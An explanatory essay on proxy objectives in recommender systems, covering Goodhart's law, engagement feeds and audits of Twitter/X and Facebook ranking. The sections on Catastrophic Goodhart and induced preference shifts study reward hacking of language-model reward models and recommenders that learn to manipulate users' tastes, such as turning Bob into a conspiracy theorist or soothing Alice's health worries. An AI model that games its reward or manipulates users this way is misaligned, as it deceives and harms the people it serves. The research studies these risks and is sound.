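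The true value can rise even when an attribute ends up at its floor. If the recommender had started with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, the same optimisation would have raised the true value from 10 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to guarantee a loss. The first is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, ends in a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further unit of revenue uses more resources, or adds less value, than the one before. If instead a unit of revenue always made up for a lost unit of well-being, the trade would never become a bad one. The second condition is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of true value, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising a fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually push the true value below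 that level.

The model therefore depends on the attributes competing with each other. If a contented community also brought in more revenue, optimising revenue as the proxy would partly protect well-being, and the loss could be smaller or absent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One is a machine that leaves unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, but such a machine is hard to build because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown.

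The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because a machine could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anybody reacted. In that case, the only safe course is to switch it off at once. The authors therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes no more from the omitted attributes than it needs to raise the proxy. They also define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value added by spending a small amount of extra resources on it. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, raising it also raises the true value, as long as the world stays close to its present state. Designers can then choose the attributes again after each small step, provided the machine doesn't change the world faster than they can respond.

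In the example, the designers' proxy is right at first, because revenue and engagement quality each start with a sensitivity of 0.17, against 0.08 for diversity and well-being. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and past that point the proxy should contain diversity and well-being instead. But to notice this change, the designers need to know how well the community is doing, which they left out because they could not easily measure it.

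### When a high score is mostly error

A proxy can also include everything that matters but measure it inaccurately. Suppose that each item's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An item with a score of x then has an expected true value of x/2, because value and error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average.

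This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it is fairly harmless. The score exaggerates how good the best items are, but an item with a higher score is still better on average. A larger error variance shrinks the expected value further, to x/4 if the variance is 3, but the expected value still rises with the score.

The results change if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare but not extremely rare. In the last column of this table, the error follows a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, with variance 3. The true value is still normal with variance 1.

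| Score | Expected value, normal error with variance 1 | Expected value, normal error with variance 3 | Expected value, heavy-tailed error with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors of variance 1, a score of 10 most likely comes from a value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two fairly large numbers are far more probable than one enormous one. With the heavy-tailed error, a value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as a value of 5 and an error of 5. In that case, a very high score mainly indicates a very large error, and the item is probably ordinary.

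In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this for a broad class of distributions. If value and error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, raising the minimum score for selection eventually brings the average value of the selected items back to the average of all items. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, stricter selection instead raises the average value without limit.

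Their main concern was the training of language models against a reward model. Developers usually limit this training with a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model:

KL divergence = Σ P(output) × log(P(output)/Q(output))

Here Q is the probability that the original model gives a particular output, P is the probability that the trained model gives it, and the sum runs over all outputs. Developers hope that a trained model that stays close to the original will produce outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

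Kwa and colleagues showed that this hope can fail when the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's scores follow the Student's t distribution above, and training makes one answer in 1,000 score above 10,000. The average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02, because the other 999 answers are the same as before. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average again rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. With normally distributed scores of variance 1, the same rise would require a divergence of 50. If the true value has a light tail, such a small divergence barely changes it, so nearly all of the increase in score is error.

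The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. The authors think it more likely that, under the usual penalty, the score and the divergence would both grow, which might allow the true value to grow as well. An upper limit on the score also prevents the problem in its pure form. A ranking score like X's has such a limit because it is a weighted sum of probabilities, but a score with a limit can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over its whole range. Limits also have a drawback. If developers cap the reward of a program that trades shares, it has no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

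Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on text from a chatbot but were harder to classify on random text. The smaller model's scores on random text also looked roughly normal. A search for texts with unusually high scores found nothing extreme. Using the best of them in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This suggests light tails, but the study tested only two small models of that period, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

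If tails are light and errors are independent of value, optimising the score should keep improving the true value. Yet experiments had found that too much optimisation against a reward model makes true performance worse. The authors favour the explanation that errors depend on value. In their example, the error is zero for very good and very bad items but has a variance of 4 for middling ones, whose value lies between −1 and 1. The score is right on average at every level of value, and no tail is heavy. Even so, a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling item with a large error as from an item whose value is above 6. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the selected items returns to 0.

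A platform could have this problem if its quality model scored excellent and terrible articles accurately but mediocre ones erratically. Checking that the model is unbiased would not reveal it. The platform would have to run a separate check, asking people whether the highest-scoring items are any good.

### What people do and what they want

So far the true value has been a fixed quantity that somebody could in principle check, but a platform that relies on engagement has to infer it from behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may love crisps or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

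Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time.

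On average, the considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). For a user who visits at all, this gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes the session longer and reduces its value. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items per visit:

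| p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row a visit would leave the user worse off, and the considered self foresees this and stays away. If a platform gradually raised p, engagement would double and then collapse. If the platform can change only p, the feed with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

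Engagement can also rise for a good reason. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875, sessions again last eight items, but the user gets a net value of 8 instead of 2. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which change it has made. Return visits would help a little, since people in this model come back only if a visit is worth something to them, but the platform still could not tell how much it is worth.

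Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that engagement is a reasonable proxy when no available content appeals much to impulse and all of it is about equally valuable. In that case, the feed with the most engagement is nearly the best one for the user. When the two feeds differ, the more engaging one must either appeal more to impulse or hold the user's interest for longer with less valuable items, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

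Surveys can help distinguish the cases. The platform could check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, or ask people how long they want to spend on it and compare this with how long they stay. Even a few answers can show where engagement is a safe guide. Minimising regretted time would be a poor objective, because a platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

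The model deliberately assumes that the company wants only to make users happy, so none of the damage comes from the pursuit of profit. It also simplifies a good deal by assuming that items are independent of each other, that users can predict how much a visit will be worth, and that the considered self's wishes count as the person's real ones.

That last assumption cannot come from the behavioural data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, modelled a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

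Someone who watches videos until two in the morning might be perfectly rational and want to watch until two. She might want exactly the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. She might want nothing and simply act this way. Or she might want to sleep and have trouble stopping. All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so more observation cannot show which is correct.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits it. Turning the behaviour into one of the first three accounts takes only a few more lines, such as "she wants whatever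 she does", so these accounts are among the simplest. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds almost nothing, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a set of wants from its exact opposite.

The authors proved that the absurd accounts are simple in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, because a full description of human biases would include a lot of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are rational.

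The observer needs a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting foolishly. Armstrong and Mindermann think the way forward is to look for a small set of such assumptions. The previous model makes one such assumption when it divides a person into two selves. Surveys need an assumption too, because answering a question is also behaviour. A platform that trusts the answers assumes that people know what they want and say so.

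### When a system can change what people want

People's wants also change, and a recommender can affect how they change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. If the reward is engagement over months, the best strategy may include changing users' tastes to make them easier to engage. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. This influence can arise without anyone intending it, because the software's choices affect users' future tastes, and those tastes affect its reward.

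The researchers proposed estimating a new recommender's influence on users' preferences before a company releases it. A model learns from past records how users' preferences change with what they see, then simulates how they would change under the new system. To decide which changes are suspicious, the researchers compare them with "safe" ones, such as no change, or the change that randomly chosen items would cause. For each item a user picks, they calculate how much she values it given the tastes she has developed, and subtract how much she would have valued it given the tastes she would have after a safe change. If the two values are 8 and 3, then 5 points of her apparent satisfaction depend on the recommender's influence.

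With simulated users, the recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse on this measure than one that maximised only immediate engagement. This second recommender in turn scored 40% worse than one with a penalty for unsafe changes. The experiment shows that the incentive can have this effect and that a penalty can reduce it, but only for users who behave like the simulated ones. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. The penalty also discourages any change that is not on the list of safe ones, including changes that people would welcome.

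Some of the same researchers then asked which of a person's changing wants a system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to let a person's reward function change over time, including in response to the system's actions. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates being shown more at +100.

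A system that scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment will accept −100 the first time to get +100 every time afterwards. If doing nothing scores 0, the system's total is above that from the third step onwards. The researchers argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when they click.

Using Bob's earlier wants would protect him here, but it can also trap people in those wants. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wants, it will show him conspiracy theories forever. A therapy chatbot that learned what a client approved of at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

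Optimising for what people will want later creates the opposite danger. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. If the developers trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health because that works better than helping her eat well. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

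One alternative is to use idealised wants, the ones a person would have with full information and without the system's interference. The 2022 work started from a version of this idea, based on how an omniscient user's preferences would develop, and used random recommendations as a rough substitute. Nobody can observe idealised wants, so someone has to decide what the ideal conditions are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium, a well-known philosophical proposal in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they fit together, but note that it remains vague and disputed.

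Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives in 2024. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. The mathematics also leaves out context that people rely on when they judge these cases. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who comes to value an activity they first disliked, and that influence might look like good teaching. The comparison covers eight objectives and a set of small examples, so it doesn't prove that no acceptable objective exists. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wants count.

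### Weak optimisers and revised objectives

An engineer might object that most of this concerns machines that optimise one fixed objective without end. A platform's recommender is much weaker, and its makers test each change and rewrite the objective when something goes wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that propose limiting the power of optimisation for this reason.

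The objection largely succeeds against the result on omitted attributes. In the recommender example, moderate optimisation raised the true value from 18.8 to 20, and stopping there would have been best. Regular revision is also one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived. But revision helps only if the people doing it look at what the objective left out. A team that judged each change by revenue and engagement quality would have approved every step as the true value fell to 14.1.

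An optimiser's strength also depends on how many items it chooses from. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table above, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would typically score 10 or more, and the expected value at a score of 10 is lower than at 4. A recommender that sorts a thousand posts and shows the first one could therefore be selecting mostly for error. Companies can test whether their platforms have errors like this by having people rate items from the very top of the ranking and comparing these ratings with those of items slightly further down.

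The result on impulsive and considered selves holds even when optimisation is weak, because every small increase in p lengthens the session and lowers its value. Frequent A/B tests make this worse if the company judges them by engagement, since each test that raises p will look like a success. Surveys can correct this, within the limits of what people are willing and able to report.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not involve optimisation, so it holds even with weak machines and frequent revisions, though both affect how much it matters. The result only rules out doing without an assumption about what people want. A company that starts from a reasonable assumption and makes small, reversible changes can survive being somewhat wrong.

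A system that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to change its users' preferences, so limiting how far it plans is a useful but imperfect control, according to the 2024 work. A short horizon can create other incentives to influence people, and in the 2022 simulation even the recommender that planned only for the next click shifted users' tastes. Revising the objective is also less reliable for this problem than for others, because the usual way to discover that an objective is wrong is to ask the users, and Bob, once he has become a conspiracy theorist, will say he likes his feed. A company could compare his answers with those of similar people randomly assigned to a different feed, which would reveal that the feed had changed him, but it would still have to decide which group's preferences to follow.

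## Audits of what engagement-ranked feeds show people

Proofs establish what an objective would do under stated assumptions. To find out what a running feed does, researchers can audit it by recording the posts it shows real users and comparing them with the posts another rule would have chosen.

Published code cannot replace such an audit. Twitter released much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, but withheld the trained models and the data behind them because publishing them would have violated users' privacy. Without these, nobody outside the company can work out why a user saw a particular post or which kinds of post the system favours (Arvind Narayanan, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Two research groups instead asked users to install a browser extension that copied their feeds.

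### Ratings of posts from two feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter from 11 to 27 February 2023, a few months before it became X. They recruited 806 adults in the United States who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts of each person's algorithmic feed and covered the page so that the participant could not read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown.

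Participants then rated the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged how far left or right the post was and whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and reported how it made them feel about their own side and the other.

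The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They measured each difference between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed. Positive numbers mean more of the quality in Twitter's algorithmic feed:

| Rating | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
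| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also selected posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 SD. After reading its selections, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). These were reactions to single posts, and they may not last. Milli and colleagues point to an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others (2023), which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on such feelings after up to three months.

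Across all posts, people wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones (last row of the table), which limits what critics of engagement can conclude. They wanted its political choices less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so their behaviour favoured the algorithm more clearly than their answers did. The model of an impulsive and a considered self would predict such a gap, although the audit did not test why people engaged with any post.

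The results did not support one of the researchers' five hypotheses, that the algorithm's posts would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They had expected this because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers reported more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Readers can misjudge an author's mood, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the posts' emotions, partisanship and hostility. It could read only the text, not the pictures, but the results were in the same direction. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. Some 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%.

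### Sorting by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty posts 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. They kept the ten highest-scoring posts and broke ties at random. This part was exploratory, and nobody scrolled through the resulting feed.

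Posts in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranking, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The posts were also less partisan and hostile. Some of the improvement in readers' moods was to be expected, because in one sitting the same person rated both how a post made them feel and whether they wanted more like it.

Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Similarly, the feed became less partisan mainly by losing posts from the other side. A Democrat's feed, for example, would lose posts by Republicans and attacks on Democrats but keep the attacks on Republicans. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how the posts made readers feel about either side.

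A feed can thus match its users' wishes better and still give them a more one-sided picture of politics. Designers who also want people to understand their opponents have to add that aim to the objective, because ranking by users' wishes for single posts will not achieve it. Milli and colleagues tried a small addition of this kind, breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility instead of at random. With three possible answers and twenty posts, at least seven posts must share a score, so there were always ties to break. The rule greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side than the other two feeds did.

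The one-sidedness may partly reflect how few posts were available. The researchers could choose from only about twenty per person, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more to choose from. Agan and others had found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking them to reflect would not remove it.

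### Values people hold and values the algorithm promotes

Whether someone wants to see a post is a narrow measure of what they care about. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured people's general values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each person's values with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 basic values, which Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had used to re-rank feeds for *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. A language model trained on human annotations then labelled the values that each post expressed.

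The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that a participant followed. They estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed, and called those values amplified. The algorithm amplified posts expressing what Schwartz calls conservation, which includes tradition, following rules and the security of society. It also amplified posts expressing openness to change, but less strongly. It demoted posts about status and power, and posts about caring, dependability, concern for everyone and protecting nature.

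To compare these results with what people valued, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's places in the two orderings. ρ is 1 when the orderings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose there are four values instead of 19, and a user ranks caring first, then freedom, tradition and power. If the accounts she follows express caring most, then tradition, freedom and power, the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is 0.8. If the algorithm amplifies tradition most, then power, freedom and caring, ρ is −0.8.

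The real correlations were much weaker. On average, users' values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.150 with the values the algorithm amplified. People had evidently chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, while the algorithm's selection from those accounts' posts leaned slightly against those values.

The negative correlation describes how the algorithm changes the mix of posts, not the resulting mix. Suppose a user values caring more than tradition, and 30% of the posts from accounts she follows are about caring and 10% about tradition. If the algorithm shows her 27% and 13%, it has demoted caring and amplified tradition, but she still sees about twice as many posts about caring. A feed can therefore have a negative correlation and still broadly reflect its user's values.

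Democrats and Republicans followed accounts that matched their values equally well. The other correlations differed by party:

| Users' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by X, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values amplified by X, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values that users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
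| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The replication, also preregistered, confirmed the negative result for Democrats and the gap between the parties. The result for Republicans changed sign but was close to zero in both studies. The evidence for a mismatch is therefore good for Democrats and weak for Republicans. Both groups overestimated how well the algorithm suited them.

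The rows on likes, reposts and replies cover what participants did in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected. Participants' likes and reposts matched their values well. Their replies were almost unrelated to their values, with a slight negative relation among Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm treats the replies as a sign of interest, and it shows them more such posts. They say future work needs to test this causally.

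The evidence for the loop is thin. It rests on 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The partisan gap also has simpler explanations. The researchers found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better, so an algorithm that favours widely popular posts would suit Republicans more even if nobody replied in anger. And if the researchers compared everyone with a single list of amplified values, as their description suggests, the gap could arise even if X treated all users alike, because the parties' supporters rank the values differently.

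Some summaries of the study overstate its findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. But likes and reposts made up over 90% of the recorded actions, and people gave them mostly to posts that fitted their values. The researchers' own article, Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, makes the narrower claim that people comment more often on content they disagree with than on content they agree with. The correlations for replies don't support that claim either, since they are near zero, and slightly positive for Republicans.

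### How much a reply counts

A rare action can still have a large effect on a feed if it has a large weight in the ranking score. Epstein and colleagues noted that X had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose the score counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 27. Post A, a pleasant photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, would score 0.47. Post B, a provocation with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, would score 0.83 and rank higher.

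score of A = 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.47

score of B = 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 27 = 0.83

Post B ranks first, although the user is about four times as likely to engage with post A. The user is 18 percentage points more likely to like post A but 2 points more likely to reply to post B, so post B ranks higher whenever a reply has more than nine times the weight of a like.

The ratio of 27 between the weights of a reply and a like dates from 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reported that in the file Twitter published on 31 March 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's engineers then said that those weights dated from before Elon Musk's takeover and replaced them. The new weights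 were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, a ratio of 27.

X published weights again in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to that code whose author studied it with the help of AI, gives 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If the user and the post's author follow each other, an original post gets a further 15 on the reply weight, making 20. With the weight of a like set to 1 throughout, the two posts would score as follows:

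| Published weights | Likes per reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, first version | 54 | 0.74 | 1.64 |
| 2023, revised | 27 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| August 2026 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| August 2026, user and author follow each other | 40 | 0.60 | 1.22 |

Post B now leads only narrowly when the same weights apply to both posts. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, so if the user followed A's author but not B's, B would fall to 0.24 and A would rank first. If A's author also followed the user, A would lead by 0.60 to 0.24. But the extra weight applies to any reply the model predicts, so it would raise a post likely to start a quarrel between friends as much as one likely to start a friendly chat.

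A higher weight on replies than on likes does not by itself mean that X values replies more. Twitter first set the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally to the score, and later tuned them to improve the platform's metrics, according to its documentation as quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Replies are rare, so they need a larger weight to contribute noticeably. The current system also predicts about sixty quantities, up from the fifteen in X's documentation of May 2026, so comparing two of them leaves out most of the score.

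X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment on the audit, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post on X. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that he confirmed the algorithm had once favoured replies and wrote that this was "no longer true". He called the prediction of replies the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, because angry replies caused people to see more of it. He said X had given that prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts the previous month, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

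Bier's account supports the existence of the feedback loop, and he had data that the researchers lacked, but he gave no figures that outsiders could check. The published code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which quadruples the weight, so "15x" was probably a loose description. When X introduced the change, Bier gave a different reason. He said that friends' responses had not been prominent enough, which made the replies feel like a "battleground" with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

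Neither audit can be confidently matched to a set of weights. Milli and colleagues collected their data before Twitter had published any, and X may have changed the 2023 weights by the autumn of 2024, when Epstein and colleagues collected theirs. Narayanan notes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that platforms keep such weights separate from the code because they adjust them frequently. Both audits also predate the model that X uses now.

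### Whether the objective is the cause

The audits establish that algorithmic ranking selected different posts than the alternatives did, but not that the objective caused the difference, because the feeds also differed in other ways. In 2023 Twitter's algorithmic feed included posts from accounts the user did not follow, which the chronological feed left out. The code that Twitter published a month after the first audit also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. If subscribers wrote angrier posts, this boost would have made the feed angrier regardless of the weights on likes and replies.

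Epstein and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing only posts from followed accounts. Their comparison still measures the combined effect of everything X does to those posts, including its filters, boosts, preference for variety and weighted sum of predicted actions.

Algorithms also influence chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that people often follow accounts an algorithm has recommended, and that authors learn to write what the algorithm rewards. Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one may therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

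A better test would randomly assign users to different weights and leave the rest of the system alone. Only X could run this test, but outsiders can come closer to it on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed. Around the US election of November 2024, researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on Bluesky to one of three rankings they had built. The engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content, according to Northwestern IPR's *Detox for Social Media*. This makes it more plausible that ranking by engagement produced part of the anger in the Twitter audit, although an experimental ranking differs from a company's in many details.

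Even a perfect experiment on the objective would need a measure of what people value, and a questionnaire is only a proxy for that. Milli and colleagues asked about posts "like" the one shown, which participants could take to mean posts with the same author, topic or tone. Someone might say no to upsetting news about a war and still think it important to hear about it. Participants answered these questions for about twenty posts in a row, so some may have tired, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

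The questionnaire on general values is a less direct measure of what people want in their feeds. Researchers can learn from it that a person cares about nature, but not whether she wants to read about it on X. She might prefer to follow politics there and enjoy nature by going for a walk. Using a language model to label the values a post expresses adds further uncertainty, because people who hold a value can dislike the way a post expresses it.

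A feed built to match these answers would miss any values they don't capture. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds aligned with people's values could become echo chambers, which he called "very scary". He guessed, without data, that many people also want to see diverse posts and engage with people unlike themselves, but conceded that the 19 values he measured may not include this wish.

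## What platforms report from changing their own objectives

Platforms can run the test that the audits lacked by giving randomly chosen users different weights. Some results have become public through company posts and leaked documents. Companies tend to publish changes that went well, and journalists tend to report documents that reveal problems, so neither source gives a representative sample of what platforms have tried. Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests.

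### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook gave its News Feed a new objective. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the feed had ranked posts by signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also favour posts that started conversations between people who cared about each other. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it. He cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos.

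The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described in the Wall Street Journal. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points to each interaction:

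| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The formula did not account for whether a conversation was friendly. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned 480,000 points before any multiplier, the same as 480,000 likes.

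BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of that year, but Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%, which is what one would expect from the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

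The change worked by the company's usual measures. In tests run in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly rose. There was less evidence that the change benefited users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the results of Facebook's comparisons with users who had kept the old ranking. The number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months, although Zuckerberg had given well-being as the reason for the change.

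### The weight of an angry reaction

Facebook revised the weights several times. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced the changes for the Washington Post from internal documents. The table gives the value of each reaction in likes:

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

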